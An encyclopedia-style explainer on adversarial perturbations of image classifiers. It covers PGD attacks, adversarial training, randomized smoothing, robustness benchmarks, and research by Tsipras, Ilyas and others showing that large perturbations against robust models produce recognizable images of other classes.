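# Adversarial perturbations that turn images into other classes in robust image classifiers

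## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and robust training

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image chosen to make the classifier mislabel it. Changes too small for people to notice can fool a standard model, which is trained only to label unaltered images correctly. Some training methods produce robust models, which are much harder to fool in this way. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that larger adversarial perturbations for robust models often make images look like other classes.

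### Images as points

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers mostly rescale the values to between 0 and 1, so a step of 1 in the file becomes 1/255.

Research in this field mostly uses two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplanes, cats, frogs, trucks and so on), and its images are 32 by 32 pixels. With three color values per pixel, each image has 3,072 values. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and classifiers usually receive its images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. A CIFAR-10 image can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each value. Altering the image moves the point, and the distance moved measures how much the pixel values have changed.

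For each input, the network computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal, so crossing it changes the prediction. A two-class linear classifier computes w·x + b and predicts the class from the sign. Its boundary is flat, and the distance to it from an image x is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. A deep network has a curved boundary and no such formula, so finding a nearby input on the other side requires a search.

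The search uses the input gradient of the loss. The loss is a number used in training that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The input gradient has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. It therefore has the same shape as the image and can be displayed as a picture.

### Perturbations and their budgets

An attack adds a perturbation δ to an image x whose correct class is y. It succeeds if the network gives x + δ a class other than y and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. This is the usual definition, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) states it in this form. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class counts as success, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular class, called the target class.

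The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget allows a few large changes or many small ones. For example, an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

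An ℓ2 size is hard to interpret without the image size. Dividing it by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the root-mean-square change per value. For an ℓ2 perturbation of 30 on a 224 by 224 colour image, this is 30 / √150,528, or about 0.08 on the 0 to 1 scale, roughly 20 steps out of 255. A change of this size is plainly visible but leaves most of a photograph intact. On a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 perturbation of 30 would change each value by 0.54 on the same average, and would be larger than the typical ℓ2 distance between two images of random noise that size, which is about 23.

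Small changes to pixel values can have a large effect because there are so many of them. To a first approximation, the change in loss is the sum, over all pixel values, of each value's change times its gradient entry. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the loss rises most when every value shifts by the full ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the entries' absolute values. With 150,528 terms, this sum can be large even if each term is tiny. Under an ℓ2 budget, the loss rises most when the changes are proportional to the gradient, so values with larger gradient entries change more.

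### Projected gradient descent

That approximation only holds close to the starting image, so a single big step often overshoots or misses. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

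xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where L is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns a point to the allowed region around the original image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10: a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. The procedure runs as follows.

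1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the image.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by 2/255, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Wherever a value has gone more than 8/255 from the original, set it back to the limit. Keep all values between 0 and 1 as well.
5. Go back to step 2 until ten steps are done.

If a value was 100 out of 255 in the original and 105 after the random start, and its gradient entry stays positive, it goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108, the highest value allowed. Ten steps of 2 can move a value by 20, more than the 16 between the lowest and highest allowed values, so a value that starts at one limit can still reach the other.

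A targeted attack takes steps that reduce the loss for the target class, making that class more probable. With an ℓ2 budget, each step uses the gradient rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation whose ℓ2 norm exceeds the budget.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the budget, so the case for trusting it is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended at many widely separated points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that their restarts might have missed rare perturbations with much higher loss.

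### Adversarial training

The same search can serve to train the network. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that solve

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack. It is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can produce for one image and the current weights. The E is an average over images and their correct labels. The outer minimum is the training, the search for weights that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible. If the worst-case loss for an image is low enough, no perturbation within the budget can change the network's classification of it.

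In practice, PGD perturbs every image in the current batch at each training step, and the network then updates its weights on the perturbed images, with their original labels, as it would on ordinary ones. As the weights change, old perturbations stop working and PGD has to find new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

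The ε in the objective is the training budget. It is a property of the finished model and does not limit how far someone may later perturb an image. A large-budget perturbation is several times larger than the training budget, and a researcher makes it by following the finished model's gradient. For example, on a model with an ℓ2 training budget of 3, a perturbation of size 30 is ten times the largest allowed in training.

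Robustness tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve this accuracy when training images were scarce, but lowered it once the network had the full dataset. They explained the loss with an artificial two-class problem. One feature of each input agrees with the label 95% of the time, and thousands of others are each only faintly related to it. For example, there could be 10,000 of these weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label. Averaging them gives the right answer more than 99% of the time, so a standard model will rely on them. But a perturbation that moves each one by 0.06 against the label reverses the direction of the average, and accuracy falls below 1%.

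Faint features like these are called non-robust features. They predict the class, but a small perturbation can reverse them. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on this problem, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. The proof does not establish whether photographs are like this.

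### Randomized smoothing

With adversarial training, the only evidence that a given answer is safe is that known attacks have failed. Randomized smoothing provides a proof. It runs an existing classifier on many copies of the image, each with different random (Gaussian) noise, and returns the most frequent answer. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it barely changes how often the classifier gives each answer.

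Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how far the guarantee reaches. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading class wins a share p of the votes and the runner-up a share q, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, R is about 0.64. Since p and q come from sampling, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. The underlying classifier also has to cope with noisy images, and that costs accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of answers as correct for every perturbation up to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, using a model with 67% clean accuracy. At a norm of 3 they could certify 12%, and clean accuracy was down to 44%.

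### How robust current models are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

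*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, maintains the usual ranking, which scores models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. It also accepts results from attacks that other researchers tailor to a particular model, which sometimes lower the measured accuracy. On its CIFAR-10 leaderboard, one model's accuracy falls from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under a tailored attack, and another's falls from 71.28% to 64.20%.

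The highest-ranked model for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained it with 300 million synthetic images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report a more recent and higher result, 74.97%, which the ranking does not include. They used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches.

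| Test images and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Standard model | 94.78% | 0% |
| | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Best in Croce and colleagues | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| | Wu and colleagues | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Standard model (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0% |
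| | Best in Croce and colleagues (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

These numbers vary slightly with the choice of test images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% robust and 79.7% clean accuracy for a robust Swin-L on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. The model's training used only three PGD steps per image.

Robust models generally have lower clean accuracy than comparable standard models. The best robust ImageNet model in the table has higher clean accuracy than the standard one, but it uses Swin-L, a much larger and newer network than the standard model's ResNet-50. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with standard ones, matching the architectures where possible. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, 3.5 points lower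 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 0.5, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because all 30 comparisons there match the architecture exactly, while many of the CIFAR-10 ones use a close relative. Bunzel also found that the ten most robust models were about 6 points behind the best standard model on CIFAR-10 and 13 points behind on ImageNet, but those gaps include differences in architecture and training data.

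More computing power will probably not close the rest of the gap in robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and extrapolated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for their record model. They then showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against that model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the image enough that its original label no longer fitted, even though no pixel value had moved by more than 8/255. For example, people disagreed about whether an image that was originally of a horse still showed one.

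## The original images and the path between classes

Bartoldson and colleagues found that an attack within an ordinary budget sometimes alters an image so much that its label no longer fits. Six years earlier, Tsipras and colleagues had produced such changes on purpose, using PGD to alter images far beyond the budgets their models were trained with.

The experiments used three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. MNIST contains grayscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values each. Restricted ImageNet was created for the study because adversarial training is much harder on the full ImageNet. It merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) and leaves out the rest. The dog class combines 118 of the original classes, and the frog class combines three. For each dataset, the experiments compared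 a standard model with robust models of the same architecture, some trained with an ℓ2 budget and others with an ℓ∞ budget. The architecture for Restricted ImageNet was ResNet-50.

### What the gradients look like

Tsipras and colleagues began by displaying input gradients as images. The standard models' gradients looked like noise, while the robust models' gradients followed edges and other features that matter to a person looking at the photograph. The team only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest for display, so the outlines came from the models and not from image processing. Earlier researchers had needed more elaborate techniques to get recognizable patterns out of standard networks.

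The comparison includes ten randomly chosen images, so careful selection is unlikely to explain the result. But Tsipras and colleagues judged by eye that the robust gradients align with human perception, and they called these experiments exploratory. Researchers still build on the observation. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), for example, uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer generated images toward a chosen class.

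### Budgets large enough to change the class

Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with a large perturbation budget to see what an image turns into after many steps. The attack was untargeted, so the model's gradients determined which other class the image turned into.

The table gives the budgets, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Norm | | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
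| ℓ2 | Training budget | 1.5 | 0.314 | 1 |
| | Budget for the pictures | 4 | 4.7 | 40 |
| | Ratio | 2.7 | 15 | 40 |
| ℓ∞ | Training budget | 0.3 | 4/255 | 0.005 |
| | Budget for the pictures | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| | Ratio | 1 | 8 | 50 |

On Restricted ImageNet, an ℓ2 perturbation of size 1 changes pixel values by a root-mean-square average of less than one step out of 255, and one of size 40 changes them by about 26 steps. If the larger perturbation were confined to a tenth of the values, each of those could change by a third of the full range, which is enough to draw an eye or a patch of fur.

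The perturbed images looked like noisy versions of the originals with the standard models, but with the robust models they tended to show prominent features of another class, and people could often mistake them for images of that class. The standard and robust models were trained differently but had the same perturbation budget, so the size of the budget alone cannot explain the difference.

The ℓ∞ images of MNIST digits are an exception because their perturbation budget is no larger than the one used in training. A robust model trained with that budget still classified 89.92% of digits correctly under attack, so most of these perturbations would not have changed its prediction.

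Tsipras and colleagues remarked that perturbations this large can "truly change the class" of an image, and that training against them would therefore be impossible. Adversarial training keeps the original labels, so if the budget is large enough to turn a dog into a bird, the model is trained to answer "dog" for a picture of a bird and "bird" for similar pictures elsewhere in the training set. In their CIFAR-10 results, clean accuracy already fell from 88.38% to 75.75% when the ℓ2 training budget rose from 0.314 to 1.25, which is only about a quarter of the budget for the pictures.

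This changes what a successful attack means. Counting every answer other than the original label as a success only makes sense while that label is still correct, which is why attacks use a small budget. Suppose PGD starts from a photograph of a dog and gets both a standard and a robust model to answer "bird". If the standard model's image still plainly shows a dog with added noise, its answer is a mistake. If the robust model's image now looks like a bird, "bird" is a reasonable answer, and the model is not being fooled in the usual sense. Smaller perturbations can still fool it. Under attack at its training budget of 0.314, the robust CIFAR-10 model classified 68.69% of images correctly, so it got nearly a third wrong, either unaltered or after a barely visible change.

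A perturbation's size alone does not determine whether it changes an image's true class. In the guest lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* at Berkeley, Goodfellow (2016) presented three perturbations, each with an ℓ2 norm of 3.96, almost the same as the MNIST budget of 4. One changed the true class, a random one did not, and one produced an image that belonged to no class. Goodfellow called 3.96 small and gave 7 as a typical size, which is the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation that changes all 784 pixel values of a digit by 0.25.

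Following the gradients of these robust models led to recognizable images of other classes, so the gradients contain useful information. Tsipras and colleagues took this as further evidence that adversarial training does not necessarily obfuscate gradients. Defenses that obfuscate gradients only appear to work because they make the gradient useless to an attacker. The network can still be as fragile as before, and a different attack will break it.

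Tsipras and colleagues wrote that the effect "tends" to happen and that people can "often" see the new class, but they did not count the failures. They had no numerical measure of how plausible an image looked, and they did not ask human raters to name the class, as later researchers did. Their pictures are good evidence that the effect exists, because the contrast with standard models is large and the comparison is fair. But the pictures don't show whether it works for 95% of images or for 40%, or whether it is harder to produce for some pairs of classes. The high-resolution pictures are also all of animals, which share eyes, limbs and textures, so turning one class into another may be easier in these pictures than between animals and vehicles.

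### Blending an image with its perturbed version

The pictures so far show only where PGD ends. To fill in the path, Tsipras and colleagues blended the original image x with the perturbed image x_adv:

x(t) = (1 − t)x + t·x_adv

The blended image is the original at t = 0 and the perturbed image at t = 1. At t = 0.5, every pixel value is halfway between the two. For robust models, the researchers described the series as a smooth and perceptually plausible transition from one class to another. Until then, such transitions had mostly required generative models (networks trained to produce images) or hand-designed methods for particular subjects.

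Blending the pixels of two unrelated photographs normally works badly because it doesn't turn one object into the other. Halfway between the photographs, each object is transparent and its outline has half its usual contrast, as in a double exposure. If a dog stands on the left of one photograph and a bird sits on the right of the other, the blend contains a faint dog and a faint bird.

The perturbed image is not an unrelated photograph, however. It is x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, so the formula simplifies to

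x(t) = x + t·δ

The blend is the original image plus a growing share of the perturbation. Much of the background and the general layout stay in place because the image barely changes where δ is close to zero. Where δ is large, it tends to build on what is already there, since the gradients of robust models follow the edges in the image. A contour can darken or a texture can gradually appear without a second scene having to fade in. The original and the fully perturbed image are also fairly close together. On Restricted ImageNet they are at most 40 apart, whereas two photographs with a root-mean-square difference of 0.35 between their values are about 136 apart.

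This straight line is not the route that PGD took, since PGD can change direction at every step. The procedure therefore does not guarantee that the images in between will look plausible, so it is a finding that they do. The formula does guarantee a smooth series between any two images. If the model's prediction differs between the two ends, the line must cross a decision boundary, but the pictures do not show where, or whether the prediction changes at the same point as a person's judgment would.

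For a standard model, the same formula instead shows the original image with gradually stronger noise, because the perturbed image is the original with noise added. The prediction probably changes near the beginning. Perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.314 cut the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 92.20% to 8.80%, and a path of length 4.7 reaches that distance at t = 0.07. The model would then misclassify a picture that is still recognizably the same for the remaining 93% of the path.

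### Interpolating inside the network

The blend can't connect two given photographs, because only its starting point is a real image and PGD produces the other end. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) connects two given photographs with a different procedure. It uses the network's representation of an image, R(x), which is the list of values in the last layer before the class scores. This list has far fewer entries than the image has pixel values.

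For two images x₁ and x₂ and a number λ between 0 and 1, they looked for the image

x_λ = the x that minimizes ‖ λR(x₁) + (1 − λ)R(x₂) − R(x) ‖₂

The procedure has three steps.

1. Compute the representations of both images.
2. Take the weighted average of the two representations.
3. Use gradient descent on the pixel values to find an image whose own representation is as close as possible to that average.

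Repeating this for a series of λ values gives a path that is straight in representation space but usually curved in pixel space. The search took 10,000 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 1,000, which is effectively no limit because two images of this size can be at most 388 apart.

With a robust ResNet-50, the resulting images changed plausibly from one photograph to the other, without the "ghosting" of a pixel blend. The model had an ℓ2 training budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, and its accuracy was 92.39% on clean images and 81.91% under attack. The standard ResNet-50 had 98.01% clean accuracy and 4.74% under attack, and its intermediate images looked much like pixel blends. The search started from a pixel blend, and Engstrom and colleagues showed that a standard model can give nearly identical representations to two images that look completely different. The search can therefore reach the average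 representation through changes too small to see, so the image still looks like the original blend.

The network's class scores are a linear function of R(x), so if the search reaches the average exactly, each score changes linearly along this path as λ goes from 0 to 1. The difference between any two scores also changes linearly, so it can be zero at most once unless the two scores are equal along the whole path. A path from a dog to a bird therefore crosses the boundary between those two classes exactly once, although a third class may have the highest score for part of the way. The pixel blend can cross that boundary more than once, because the network is not linear in the pixels.

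The pixel blend shows where a robust model's gradients lead from a given image, while the representation method shows that points between the network's encodings of two real images correspond to images that people can make sense of. This method works for any two images, even two of the same class, whereas a generative network can usually interpolate only between images it has produced.

Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the representation method and also made targeted, large-budget perturbations on Restricted ImageNet. They perturbed a turtle toward the crab class and a fish toward the insect class, using 1,000 PGD steps and an ℓ2 budget of 500. They compared a standard model with two adversarially trained models, one trained with one PGD step per image and the other with seven. The perturbed images resembled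 the target class for both robust models, though slightly less distinctly for the model trained with one step. For the standard model, they hardly differed from the originals.

Goodwin and colleagues sampled their examples at random and reported that these were representative of many others. Engstrom and colleagues also drew additional pairs of photographs at random. This partly addresses the worry that the pictures were hand-picked. The study by Goodwin and colleagues is not a fully independent replication, because it used the seven-step model that Engstrom and colleagues had trained. Neither group reported ratings or a success rate.

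### Earlier signs on digits

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) credits Tsipras and colleagues with first observing that robust models have human-aligned gradients. Researchers had already found related effects on small images, mostly of digits, and Tsipras and colleagues cited that work.

The simplest case is a classifier made of radial basis functions (RBFs), which compares an image with a stored template. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested a shallow network of this kind on MNIST. In its simplest form, the probability of a class is

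p = exp( −c‖x − μ‖² )

where μ is the template and c is a positive constant. The probability is high only near the template. The gradient of log p with respect to the image is 2c(μ − x), which points straight from the image to the template. Following it adds what the template has and the image lacks, and removes the rest. If the template looks like a 7, a targeted attack toward 7 will make any digit look more like a 7. According to Tsipras and colleagues, Goodfellow reported in a 2015 talk that targeted attacks on RBF classifiers do resemble the target class, even though the classifiers had only ordinary training.

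A linear classifier is just as simple but behaves differently. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. The worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 raised this to 99%, yet the perturbation had no recognizable connection with either digit. The RBF network also made many errors under such an attack, 55.4%, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. However, RBF networks generalize badly because a template fits poorly once a digit has moved or changed shape. The deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried were also hard to train, so RBF networks were not a practical way to build robust classifiers for photographs.

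Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, got a similar effect from ordinary convolutional networks. Their method, gradient regularization, adds a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ, x, y) + λ‖∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)‖₂²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network with small input gradients changes its output slowly as the image changes. The experiments used MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and images of letters. Attacks that pushed the regularized digit classifiers toward a chosen digit often produced images that looked more like that digit than like the original.

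This led Ross and Doshi-Velez to stop measuring these attacks by accuracy, since classifying a digit as an 8 should not count as an error if the digit now looks like an 8. They also found that simpler one-step perturbations made against the regularized networks fooled the other networks equally well. That would make sense if the perturbations changed the digits themselves, although perturbations often transfer between standard models too.

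In a small pilot study, 11 people named the most plausible digit in each image without being told the original one. On MNIST, they chose the target digit for 16.4% of the images made with the regularized network and 2.0% of those made with a standard one. On house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. People also found the regularized networks' mistakes more reasonable, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p-values of 0.07 and 0.08).

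Ross and Doshi-Velez thought that adversarial training did not have this benefit. Their adversarially trained networks had only slightly more interpretable gradients than standard ones. However, they had trained these networks with a single-step attack and left them out of the pilot study, and they acknowledged that a larger study would have to include them. A year later, Tsipras and colleagues trained with PGD and found that adversarial training did have this benefit, on photographs as well as digits.

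### The conjecture about generative adversarial networks

The smooth paths reminded Tsipras and colleagues of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce similar transitions. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. They share one objective:

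min over G of max over D of E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

The discriminator is trained to distinguish real images x from generated ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. After training, gradually changing z turns one generated image into another.

Adversarial training is also a min-max problem. Tsipras and colleagues conjectured that the resemblance between the two kinds of path is not a coincidence and may come from this shared structure. They did not test this or propose a detailed mechanism. The idea is somewhat appealing because in both cases a classifier has to handle images made to defeat it, and so cannot rely on cues that are easy to fake.

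But a GAN's generator is trained to make images that pass for real ones, while PGD only has to raise the classifier's loss. Nothing in adversarial training compares PGD's images with real ones. The perturbations during training are also tiny, so the classifier never trains on an image of a dog that has been turned into a bird. If realistic features appear at large budgets, they must come from what the classifier has learned at small ones.

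Finding the same effect without a min-max problem would count against the conjecture. RBF classifiers show it, but only on digits, where the template explains everything. Gradient regularization is a less clear case. It has no explicit attack, but to first order an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the norm of the gradient, so penalizing that norm is much like training against a small attack. Randomized smoothing is a better test because it can use random noise instead of an attack, and *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* notes that smoothed models also have perceptually aligned gradients. A min-max problem therefore does not seem necessary, at least for the gradients.

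## What the perturbations of standard models contain

When PGD perturbs a photograph of a dog so that a standard model classifies it as a frog, people still see a dog, with some noise. The noise may exploit a quirk of that one network and have nothing to do with frogs, or it may contain something that real photographs of frogs share but people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this by training new networks on images in which only the perturbation matched the label.

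### Training on images with the wrong labels

The experiment has five steps.

1. Train a standard model, a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image and use PGD to perturb the image toward that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
4. Train a new model on these images in the ordinary way.
5. Test the new model on unaltered images with their correct labels.

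The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. Perturbations of either size change pixel values by about 2 out of 255 (root mean square), so people still see the original objects, and the labels look wrong to them.

Ilyas and colleagues built two training sets in this way. They drew each target class at random for the random-label set and used the class after the image's original one on the dataset's list for the shifted-label set. Frog comes after dog on the CIFAR-10 list, so every image labeled "frog" in the shifted-label set showed a dog.

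| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new models did far better, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class. The shifted-label result is stronger evidence of this, although the accuracy is lower. A network that learned from the visible objects would label real dogs "frog" and get almost every test image wrong. The new model gave the shifted answer for only 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the correct one for 43.7%, so it relied more on the faint perturbations than on the visible objects.

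As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations from a robust model whose training budget was also 0.5. Perturbations of that size rarely change such a model's answer. The new models scored 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted ones. The model trained on shifted labels gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time. At this small budget, a standard model's perturbations contain more usable information about the target class than a robust model's, even though only the robust model's perturbations become recognizable at large budgets.

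Ilyas and colleagues attribute the result to non-robust features, like the thousands of faint ones in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem, and give a formal definition. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds after the worst perturbation in the budget:

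E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

Non-robust features would also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label set. The original model's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this set.

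### Removing non-robust features from the training data

If the vulnerability comes from features in the data, ordinary training on data without those features should produce a robust model. Nobody can delete non-robust features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model as a filter. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust model's representation of it matched the representation of x. They gave the adjusted image the label of x. Any feature that the robust model ignores should therefore come from the random starting image and have no connection with the label.

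They also built a comparison set with a standard model as the filter. The table gives the results on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by a robust model | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by a standard model | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
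| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a fairly robust model, even though the training used no adversarial examples. The model's robustness changed little under attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps. The architecture and training procedure stayed the same, so they can't be the only source of the vulnerability.

The model was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because filtered images differ from natural ones. At a budget of 0.25, the model classified 62.49% of new filtered images correctly under attack, compared with 48.27% of ordinary test images. The method also requires a robust model, so it does not show that anyone could find the non-robust features without one.

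The images filtered by the standard model mostly look like the random starting images, so their labels seem wrong to people, yet a network trained on them reached 87.68% clean accuracy. Both filtered sets gave the same results with other architectures, so the new networks were not simply recovering the old network's weights.

### The debate in Distill

The journal *Distill* published six comments on this work in August 2019, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to each in *Discussion and Author Responses*. The comments did not refute the main finding, but they narrowed what it means.

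Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the new models were learning from robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. The feature is robust because a change of 0.1 can't reverse its sign. With random labels, it starts out unrelated to the label, but if PGD always moves it by 0.1 toward the target class, it becomes slightly predictive and a network can learn from it. To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label set, using ten features taken from a robust linear model. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, which is the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the leakage matters more than the comparison suggests.

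With shifted labels, the same classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance. A feature that strongly indicates "cat" still does so after the perturbation, but every cat in this set is labeled "deer", so the robust features lead to wrong predictions. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the shifted-label set for this reason. Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy obtained with this set, so 43.7% is better evidence than 63.3%.

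Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other perturbations fool a standard model without containing anything useful. The method uses the network under attack, f, and ten more networks fᵢ trained on the same data. It looks for a perturbed image x that minimizes

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where t is the target class and y the original one. The sum is small when f answers with the target class but the other ten still give the original answer. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, these perturbations fooled f 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new network's accuracy was 2.8%. With ordinary PGD it was 33.2%.

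Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or 1, so a simple linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was also robust after a single pass through the data. But once it had been trained long enough to memorize the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image, so the vulnerability came from overfitting rather than from the data.

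Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant only that the perturbations found by standard attacks contain useful features, not that all adversarial perturbations do, and that repairing flaws such as overfitting would therefore not be enough. They also stressed that their shifted-label model had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects. But that preference depends on the details of the attack. When Nakkiran used ordinary PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the new network gave the shifted answer 40.4% of the time and the correct one 23.7%.

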